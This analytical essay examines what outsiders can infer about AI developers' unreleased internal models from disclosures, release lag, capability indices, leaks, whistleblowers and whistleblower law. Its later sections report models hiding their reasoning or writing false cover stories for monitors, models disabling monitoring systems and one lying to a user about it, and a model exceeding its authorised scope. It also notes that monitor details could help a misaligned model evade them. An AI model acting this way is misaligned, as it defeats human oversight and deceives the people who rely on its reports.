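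OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* is a less selective disclosure. In February 2026, the company ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge written by outside mathematicians. It published an attempt at each problem, so everyone could see the failures. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were likely correct, and that experts had found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about. OpenAI couldn't choose a flattering set of problems, but it could have kept quiet if the model had solved none, so even this result involved some selection.

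OpenAI had asked mathematicians how to publish the October results. It approached several of them about an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies, and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which recommends that companies publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power used. OpenAI did not name the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI also left out the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, although thezvi quotes a line of the prompt telling the model to solve each problem even if it was "open".

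The missing prompts matter because OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. Outsiders can check whether a proof works, but not how much human help the model had. Engadget also described the results as confirmed by the advisory group, which had given advice on how to publish them. International Business Times, however, reported that the group had not endorsed the results.

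The release leaves out even more about internal use. As with the Riemann proof from a research version of Claude, outsiders can check the mathematics but can't tell what else staff used the model for, what systems it could reach, what monitored it during those 4,000 attempts, or whether it ever broke a rule. These gaps can be easy to miss because publishing 722 papers seems so transparent.

Mathematical results are fine to publish, but they are also easy to show off. AGMAI asked companies to stop testing proprietary models on advanced problems. OpenAI declined, saying it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences.

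### Choosing when to publish and what to count

Developers also choose when to disclose. Sam Altman says OpenAI tried its model on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, because of online rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a problem of similar importance. Peter Woit of Columbia University, who quotes Altman in *A Modest Proposal*, was sceptical of this account. If Altman is right, the public learned of the model's ability in September because of a rumour about a competitor. Without that rumour, OpenAI itself might not have known of the ability, and would have been like Dye's firms that have no evidence to disclose.

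The date of an announcement therefore shows only that the model had a capability by then, not when the capability appeared. A cluster of announcements may reflect rivalry more than a jump in progress. OpenAI's ten results in August, for example, came a few days after Anthropic had publicised cryptographic weaknesses found with Mythos Preview. Smith mentions a 2011 model in which a firm gains by waiting when other public news is coming. A developer about to release a model might similarly hold back an awkward finding until the launch, when most readers will be paying attention to other news.

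What a developer chooses to count can matter as much as when it chooses to publish. OpenAI's three hours of computing is an average for results it published, so it leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. If, for illustration, all 4,000 problems took three hours each, the total would be 12,000 hours for 372 families, or about 32 hours per family. Both figures would be accurate, but only the second includes the failed attempts made along the way.

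A result can also look more original than it is. Scientific American describes a proof by OpenAI's model Astra whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI seemed to ignore in its first press release. Proofs from an unreleased model also don't necessarily show that it is far ahead of public ones. One user quoted by thezvi said agents running on released models had already solved some of the October problems, and wondered how many of the problems required the internal model. OpenAI could help answer that by running a released model on the same 4,000 problems and publishing the results for both models.

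### What silence proves

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has applied something close to the unravelling argument to internal use. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, he wrote that reviewing public materials had left him worried that companies were using AI internally with little monitoring, even to write security-critical code and analyse safety tests. He argued that people should assume a company couldn't see all the ways its models were being used unless the company specifically said it could. He wanted companies to at least log all internal use, search the logs for signs of scheming and investigate what they found. He thought they would probably soon need controls that could intervene while a model was working.

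A company might monitor its models' internal use and never mention it. How much this weakens Adler's inference depends on how likely such a company would be to disclose its monitoring. Suppose half of 100 developers monitor internal use, and 80% of those say so publicly. Ten developers then monitor in silence and 50 don't monitor at all. Only one in six silent developers is monitoring, so silence is strong evidence that a developer doesn't monitor. If just 10% of those who monitor say so, 45 monitor in silence, and 47% of silent developers are monitoring. That is close to the 50% among all developers, so silence is almost worthless as evidence.

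How much outsiders can infer from a developer's silence probably depends on the question. Disclosing that a monitor exists carries almost no risk and makes the developer look more responsible, so silence on this point is some evidence that there is no monitor. Describing how the monitor works is riskier because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, attackers or a misaligned model could use the details to evade it. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from silence about the details. A company may also have said nothing because nobody had asked.

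OpenAI and Anthropic have since described systems that monitor internal use, so Adler's description no longer fits them. It may still have been accurate when he wrote it, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has just built its monitoring system or has just decided to disclose an older one.

Adler's rule is more convincing as a way to decide who has to produce evidence than as an estimate of what companies are doing. A developer can correct a regulator who wrongly assumes it has no monitoring by providing a short description and some records, but if the regulator wrongly assumes that monitoring exists, nobody may look into it until something goes wrong. The rule doesn't justify telling the public that a particular company has no safeguards, because silence alone can't support that claim.

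Silence is more revealing when a developer clearly knows how to measure what it leaves out. This is the case if it published a figure every quarter and then stopped, or if its own policy requires a test and the result never appears. In Dye's model, such a developer is closer to the 99% row of the table than to the 50% row.

A company's silence about problems is weak evidence that there are none. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerously widening gap between AI power and human control. Those fears became public because people talked to a journalist, and someone relying on company posts could easily have missed how widespread they were.

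### The price of disclosing more than rivals

Unravelling also requires observers to think worse of silent firms, but people often think worse of the firms that disclose. Suppose Larkfield reports that its monitor halted 41 sessions in three months, while a rival publishes nothing. A careful reader would conclude that Larkfield has a working monitor and that the rival might not. A headline writer might report 41 incidents at Larkfield and none at the rival. If enough customers and politicians read only the headline, Larkfield would have been better off publishing nothing.

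OpenAI's disclosures about its mathematics results show a mild version of this problem. In September, it claimed to have solved more than 100 unnamed problems. People complained about the lack of detail, but they couldn't check proofs they hadn't seen. The October release was far more open, and OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts within a day. Judging the two disclosures by their retractions would make the more informative one look worse.

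Charnock and colleagues describe the same risk for internal use. A developer that admits its models work with little human oversight may attract public and regulatory scrutiny, even if its competitors do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders and publishing only summaries, but concede that those outsiders may still find the practices concerning.

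Competition creates some pressure in the other direction. Charnock and colleagues think developers may improve their practices to be seen as "best in class", particularly when a competitor has publicly set a higher standard. This incentive works best for safeguards a developer can be proud of. It gives a developer much less reason to volunteer its near misses, or the share of code changes that no human reviewed, unless its competitors have to publish theirs too.

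## What released models show about unreleased ones

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, so outsiders who don't want to rely on what a developer chooses to report can score its released models and try to work out how fast it is improving. The scores can be good evidence, but the release dates are harder to interpret because staff were already using each model before its release, for a period that varies.

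### Release lag

Release lag is the time between a model becoming available to most of a developer's staff and its public release. Let *I*(*t*) be the capability of the best model that staff can use at time *t*, and *L*(*t*) the lag. If the developer eventually releases everything, the best public model at time *t* is the one that staff had *L*(*t*) earlier:

*P*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − *L*(*t*))

By the chain rule, public capability then grows at the rate

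*P*′(*t*) = *I*′(*t* − *L*(*t*)) × (1 − *L*′(*t*)).

Here *I*′ is the rate of internal progress at the earlier date, and *L*′ is how fast the lag is changing. If the lag is constant, whether it is one month or ten, *L*′ is zero and the public sees the true rate of progress, but late. A lag that grows or shrinks distorts the rate the public sees.

Suppose the internal models at Larkfield, the invented developer, improve by a steady 15 points a year on some index, and Larkfield cuts its release lag from four months to one over six months. Then *L*′ = −3/6 = −0.5, and its public models improve at 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 points a year. Over those six months, the internal models gain 7.5 points, while the public models go from 5 points behind to 1.25 behind and so gain 11.25. Public progress appears to speed up by half only because the release lag shrinks.

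Now suppose internal progress doubles to 30 points a year, and at least a month later Larkfield starts to lengthen its lag, from one month to four over six months. Then *L*′ = 0.5, so the public models improve at 30 × 0.5 = 15 points a year, the same rate as before the doubling. But the gap between the internal and public models grows from 2.5 points to 10.

When the lag between a model's internal use and its public release shrinks, public models can seem to improve faster than internal ones. This can't last long, because a four-month lag can shrink by four months at most. A shrinking lag is therefore a poor explanation if public models keep improving unusually fast for a year or more. A growing lag can hide a real acceleration for much longer, because a lag can keep growing for years.

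The formula also doesn't account for companies releasing models in steps. The lag grows as the best public model ages, then drops suddenly at the next release. With only two or three releases after a supposed change of pace, it is very hard to separate the trend from these steps.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Staff got access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Only selected partners could use it then, so the six-week gap is the lag from internal access to announcement, not to public release. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the advance as about six months of progress in two months, or in three if a full release would have taken another month.

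This claim is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. Anthropic's version, the AECI, also covers unreleased models. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation behind the ECI, Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results connect Epoch's data to Anthropic's, so ECI and AECI scores aren't directly comparable.

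*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read from Anthropic's chart. Anthropic estimated the acceleration by letting the trend's slope change at a chosen model. If the slope changes at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of about 1.9. If it changes at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of about 4.3.

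These estimates differ so much because the later bend leaves only two months of data, so the slope depends almost entirely on one model. If Mythos Preview's true score were two points lower, the slope would fall by 12 points a year on a line covering two months, but by only about 5 points a year on a line covering the five months or so since Opus 4.5. The essay's title comes from two months at 4.3 times the old pace, while the scores read off the chart give only about six months of progress.

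Both estimates also depend on release lag. To measure Anthropic's internal speed, we would want to compare the dates when staff got each model. If staff had Opus 4.6 for two weeks before its release, the eight-point gain took about a month, a rate of nearly 90 points a year. If they had it for three months, the gain took more than three and a half months, or about 26 points a year. A few weeks' uncertainty about an internal date can therefore matter as much as the choice of breakpoint.

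### Why the score jumped

Mythos Preview may simply be a much larger model. Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times the size, and leaked information placed it in a new tier above Opus. An unusually expensive training run brings future capabilities forward, but a company can't keep raising its spending at that pace. Opus 4.7 supports this explanation, because Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview and its scores fit the old trend. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations to train, which is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. The later Opus models may instead have been small for their time, a possibility that dprkay (2026) raises for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

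A skipped release could also produce a large jump, though it wouldn't by itself make progress look faster. If Larkfield gains 5 points every four months and skips a release, the public sees a gain of 10 points after eight months, which is still 15 a year. The rate looks too high when a company releases a weaker model shortly before its best one, and Anthropic did something close to this. Opus 4.6 went on sale 19 days before staff got Mythos Preview, so Anthropic must already have been well into training a much stronger model. Part of the eight-point jump is the gap between two models in development at the same time.

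The choice of benchmarks matters too, because Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its own tests, which would inflate their AECI scores. Ramez Naam, who writes about technology trends, converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, and found that it was near the existing industry trend. Todd took this to mean that the two indices disagreed, perhaps because Anthropic's has more coding tasks. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data. Naam's chart compares Mythos Preview with the whole industry, while the other compares it with Anthropic's own earlier models, so both can be right if Anthropic had been behind on the index and caught up.

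The conversion is rough. Naam had Claude do it, and the converted score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match the public figure. Todd also heard that the converted score for Mythos Preview was slightly too high, and correcting it would bring the model even closer to the trend.

Finally, Anthropic's research may really have sped up. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research, and interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not helped significantly. It conceded that this was the evidence it could least support publicly, because the details were sensitive. The claim is plausible because most staff couldn't use Mythos Preview until 24 February, so nearly all the help from AI would have come from weaker models. In February, the median estimate by Anthropic's researchers of their productivity gain from Opus 4.6 was 2x, and Todd thinks even that is too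 high.

Faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor, because their experiments still need computing power. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain its staff reported from Mythos Preview would less than double the overall pace of progress, and that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Greenblatt calculated that a true fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. He thought the real gain was nearer 1.6 times, which Todd translates into progress about 1.2 times as fast.

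Todd thinks the most plausible explanations for the jump are a fluke, catching up or an unusually large training run, and that seems right. But we can't tell from the public models whether Anthropic kept up a faster pace afterwards. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single step at Mythos with no change in pace, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. With those scores included, METR estimated growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* When dprkay redrew METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well. The error bars are large, and dprkay accepts that the apparent bends could be noise.

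### How far ahead the internal models were

In November 2026, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* directly estimated the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. Brinton used a chart from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which dates each internal model by when most employees could use it. Brinton compared the best internal model with the best public one for each day from late February, when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got an unreleased model that METR calls Model 4. The average gap was about 5 points. It rises to 5.4 when Brinton accounts for the period in which Anthropic rolled back Fable, one of its public models, and another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

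The table converts the gap to time by dividing it by each of two growth rates: Anthropic's rate before Opus 4.5, and the rate of about 29 points a year that dprkay uses for 2026.

| Average gap | At 15.5 points a year | At 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |
| 5 points | 3.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 5.4 points | 4.2 months | 2.2 months |

The faster rate gives the better estimate of the lag itself, because the gap consists of progress that Anthropic made during 2026. Staff were therefore about two months ahead of the public on average. Those two months contained as much progress as Anthropic used to make in about four. (The public frontier on Epoch's own index has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That would give 4.3 months, but on a different scale.)

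Individual models vary a lot around this average. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public releases and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which dprkay converts to three weeks of progress. The estimate may also miss earlier use by small teams, since a model counts only once most employees have it. Outsiders could make this calculation only because Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and allowed it to publish them.

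A gap in index points is also hard to translate into useful work. Todd used the AECI to estimate that Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 40 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the same index and estimated 87 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such estimates far exceed what OpenAI and Google report from real work inside their companies, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. A 5-point lead might therefore make much less difference to a company's research than to its models' benchmark scores.

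### Chips, hiring, proofs and code names

Outsiders can also look for side effects of internal use. Computing power is an obvious one, because running thousands of agents takes a lot of it, but chip purchases don't show how a company divides its chips between internal work, training models and serving customers. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in about six months, which could have happened without the company buying any more chips.

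Rental prices are similarly ambiguous. The cost of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, had been falling about 30% a year, but Todd noted in spring 2026 that it had risen 30% in four months, to around $2 an hour. He expects prices to rise if AI starts to do valuable work with each chip. An acceleration in research would therefore raise prices, but so would demand from paying customers, and Anthropic's revenue grew in the first quarter at a pace that would multiply it 81 times in a year. If a company's computing power grew much faster than its sales, that would be a stronger sign of accelerating research, but the extra chips might still be training a new model.

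Hiring can help explain progress, but outsiders can learn little from it about internal models. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year, and notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named hiring as one of the biggest causes of Anthropic's acceleration. If a company stopped hiring researchers and kept improving its models just as fast, that might suggest that AI was replacing them. The company could also have run short of money or of people worth hiring.

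Published research gives firmer evidence, because a result can prove that a model with a certain ability exists. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that made headlines in May 2026 for its mathematics. Outsiders therefore knew that the model existed and was good at mathematics about two months before OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn the model over safety concerns.

Companies can also publish technical measurements of both released and unreleased models. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the figures show a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The figures are useful, but OpenAI reported them itself, and perplexity covers only pretraining. GPT-4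 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score similarly because OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through post-training.

Some public leaderboards let developers enter models under code names, and users vote on the answers without knowing who made the models. A strong unknown model may indicate that a release is coming, and its style may reveal who developed it. But the developer chooses which version to enter and when, and a short chat doesn't show how the model performs over many hours of work. A company that never intends to release a model has little reason to enter it.

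All of these signs are even weaker for comparing companies. If Larkfield releases its models after one month and a rival waits five, Larkfield can have the better public model and the weaker internal one. *My picture of the present in AI* offers an explicit guess that AI speeds up Anthropic's engineers more than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's substantially more than Google DeepMind's. This ranking reflects both the quality of each company's models and how well the company uses them.

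### If the best models stay inside

Outsiders can use released models to judge unreleased ones only if developers eventually release their best models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere whether developers would do so. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models able to speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend or gave a mixed answer. By a broader count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

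The most common reason for keeping a model internal, in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power. One thought that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would be a waste. But ten mentioned financial pressure to release models. A start-up founder argued that companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to persuade investors. The decision to release a model therefore depends heavily on whether a company earns more by selling its computing power or using it for research, and on how long investors will wait.

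These interviews show what some well-placed people expected, but they can't establish how likely those outcomes are. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and only 25 agreed, ten of them through personal networks and recommendations. One author coded the interviews alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before Mythos Preview.

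According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, including Model 4, between July and October 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that another of the three, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Anthropic might have kept Model 2 internal because it was specialised for the company's own work, or because releasing it would have been dangerous or helped competitors. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, which shows that a newer model can be worse at the work outsiders care about most.

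Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. Even if the lag stays at two months, the gap is 2.5 points when models improve by 15 points a year and 5 points when they improve by 30. Patel also expects the lag to grow, because a release requires safeguards, legal work, agreements with cloud providers and training in skills that the company doesn't need for its own research. And if new models start to take people's jobs, each release could provoke the public and the government, while internal use would attract less attention.

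Companies could also keep releasing models on schedule but make them weaker. One interviewee expected developers to keep their largest models and sell smaller ones distilled from them, meaning trained to imitate their outputs. The formula then needs another term, *D*(*t*), for the capability that the developer holds back:

*P*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − *L*(*t*)) − *D*(*t*)

If internal models improve by 30 points a year and the company holds back 15 more points each year, public models improve by only 15 points a year, even with a constant lag. Distillation can temporarily have the opposite effect, making public models improve faster than internal ones. dprkay calculates that Anthropic's models outside the Mythos line have been improving by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line itself, and suggests that they are catching up by learning from it. Rapid improvement in cheap public models may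 therefore indicate that the company has a strong model the public can't use.

A released model still puts a lower limit on what a company's internal models can do, because a company can't sell a model it doesn't have. A regulator who wants to know whether a dangerous capability exists inside the company needs an upper limit, which the released model doesn't provide. Two of the researchers told Field and colleagues that they would treat a company's decision to keep its models internal as a milestone. From outside, that decision might look like a long gap between releases, but a failed training run or a delay to improve safety could equally cause one.

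## What employees, leaks and whistleblowers add

Employees use unreleased models, read internal incident reports and argue over what to launch, so they can learn things that outsiders can't learn from released models. Their knowledge reaches outsiders through authorised remarks, anonymous statements to journalists, leaked documents and legally protected reports of wrongdoing.

### Four ways information gets out

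An authorised remark is a public statement that an employee makes with the company's consent, such as a conference talk or a post on X. The speaker may know a great deal and can be questioned about it later, but also depends on the company for a job and usually owns shares in it. Remarks that seem to go against the company's interests are more convincing, though they may still reflect its official position. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but, as Mills notes, he was quoting an essay by his own chief executive. Outsiders can compare such remarks with system cards and with what former staff say.

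Anonymous sources can tell a journalist things that might get a named employee fired. They can also exaggerate with little risk to themselves. They may be alarmed, hold a grudge, or want to win an internal argument by making it public. The journalist usually knows who the source is and can check that they work where they claim to. Readers can't, but they can ask whether several people witnessed the same thing separately, and whether the claim is specific enough for later events to contradict it.

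A leaked document has fixed wording and often a date, so it leaves less room for exaggeration. But the leaker chooses which document to leak, and a draft may describe a plan that managers later dropped. The best checks are the company's confirmation that the document is genuine and a comparison with anything the company later publishes.

In a legally protected report, an employee tells an official or a responsible manager about a danger or a violation, and the law forbids the employer from retaliating. These laws generally require a reasonable belief, not proof, so the employee can be wrong. Officials who receive a report can demand records that no journalist could get, but the public may never learn that anyone made a report.

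### What Axios reported in November 2026

Mills reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

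Outsiders can partly check the claim about power. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts and METR's scores for Anthropic's unreleased models all show that strong internal models exist. The size of their lead is less clear. Brinton estimated an average lead of about two months for Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with "far more powerful". However, the data ended in September, and the lead could have grown since.

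The claim about control is much harder to check, because the report doesn't identify a model or a test, or say how often control failed. "Difficult, if not impossible" could describe a model that escapes once in a thousand deliberate attempts to make it do so, or one that escapes most of the time. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. These cases make the behaviour that the sources described plausible, but they don't show how common it is in the newest models.

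Readers also can't tell how many employees "many" means. Axios describes its sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of them were outside the two companies. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has 2,000 staff and 25 of them talk to a reporter. They might be 1.25% of a mostly unworried workforce, or nearly all of a 30-person team that tests whether models can be contained. If all 25 read about the same incident in the same internal post, their accounts provide little more evidence than one person's would, even if they are all sincere.

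In their quoted replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed or denied that models had hidden their reasoning. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Employees also told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* points out that the Axios article names none of these employees and includes no response from executives to that accusation.

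The report is good evidence that a fair number of well-informed people are alarmed, but weak evidence of how any particular model behaves. It could still lead to better evidence. Leading Democrats called for action within a day, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), and Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats gain subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Witnesses under oath could then be asked which model and test they are describing, and how often the behavior occurred.

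### The GPT-6.1 Astra report

Two months earlier, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This report was much easier to check. An OpenAI official then addressed it on the record, and if OpenAI had released the model in October, everyone would have known that the story was wrong or that the company had changed its mind.

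October passed without a release, and Exame later also gave safety as the reason for the delay, so the report about the decision held up well. The lack of a release alone wouldn't have confirmed the reason, since a shortage of computing power would have looked the same from outside. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, but outsiders can't tell from the version number whether it is a repaired GPT-6.1 or a different model, or how often GPT-6.1 had exceeded its limits.

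The Axios report has more sources, but the GPT-6.1 report is better evidence for its central claim because it named a model, a decision and a month.

### How Mythos Preview became known

The public first learned of Claude Mythos Preview from a leak, apparently an accidental one. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left unpublished material, including a draft announcement of the model, in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. Staff had already been using it for a month, and Anthropic officially announced it 12 days after the report.

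The leaked draft proved largely accurate. It described the most capable model Anthropic had built, in a new tier above Opus, with hacking abilities that called for a cautious release. Anthropic said much the same when it announced the model in April. One detail that changed was the tier's name, which was Capybara in the draft.

The leak's accuracy is unsurprising, because the leaked text was Anthropic's own draft of the announcement that later confirmed it. The leak showed outsiders early what the company planned to say, but gave them no independent way to check whether the model was as capable or as dangerous as Anthropic believed. Outsiders did not learn about the few dozen significant incidents in internal use until Anthropic published the system card.

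### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Speaking to outsiders can be risky even for employees whose job includes it. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The Wall Street Journal's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, traces the case to a 1 September story in The Information, which claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

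OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR.

The two sides agree on most of this but not on why the three lost their jobs. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian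 Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, while a spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

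Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published the findings of its inquiry and the disappearing messages, which might have supported either side, are gone. The inquiry suggests that OpenAI thought some real information had leaked, but it doesn't confirm The Information's reporting on Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly called that reporting "confused" but did not make clear what was wrong with it.

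The case may discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, whichever side is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. If a company fires people for breaking a rule and doesn't explain what they did, cautious colleagues will avoid anything that might resemble it. OpenAI had also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

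### From exit agreements to "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Those who signed were also forbidden to mention that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

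In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which cover illegal conduct, were too narrow because many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to end agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

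OpenAI gave up the restrictions on criticism in its 2024 exit agreements but, like every developer, kept ordinary confidentiality agreements, which restrict the sharing of information. A former employee can now say that a company is reckless, but may still be unable to reveal the test results needed to persuade others.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law to give whistleblower rights specifically to people working on frontier models. The whistleblower provisions in SB 53, EU law and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act differ considerably.

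| | SB 53 | EU | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with information from their work, including former staff, contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failure to respond to a specific danger |
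| To whom | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company, national authorities or the European AI Office | Federal officials, Congress or a superior |
| Status | In force | Reporting tool open since November 2025; protection from retaliation since August 2026 | Not yet law |

SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks as well as violations, which answers part of the complaint in the 2024 letter. But a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who reports that executives care too much about profit would not qualify for protection, and one who reports that a model conceals its reasoning would have to connect this to harm on that scale.

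SB 53 also covers few people, and an engineer who notices something alarming while maintaining servers may not count as "responsible for" assessing safety risks. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation to the authorities, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 bars developers from using confidentiality agreements to stop covered employees from making protected reports. It doesn't protect conversations with journalists or outside evaluators, so confidentiality agreements still apply to those.

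Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, aggregated and without names. The public may learn how many employees made reports, but perhaps very little about what they reported.

The European AI Office's tool accepts anonymous reports about AI developers. EU law can also protect people who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which is similar to the fourth request in the 2024 letter. But the AI Act mainly covers models placed on the European market, so a report about a model used only inside a San Francisco company may not describe a breach, and an employee there may not be able to rely on European employment protections.

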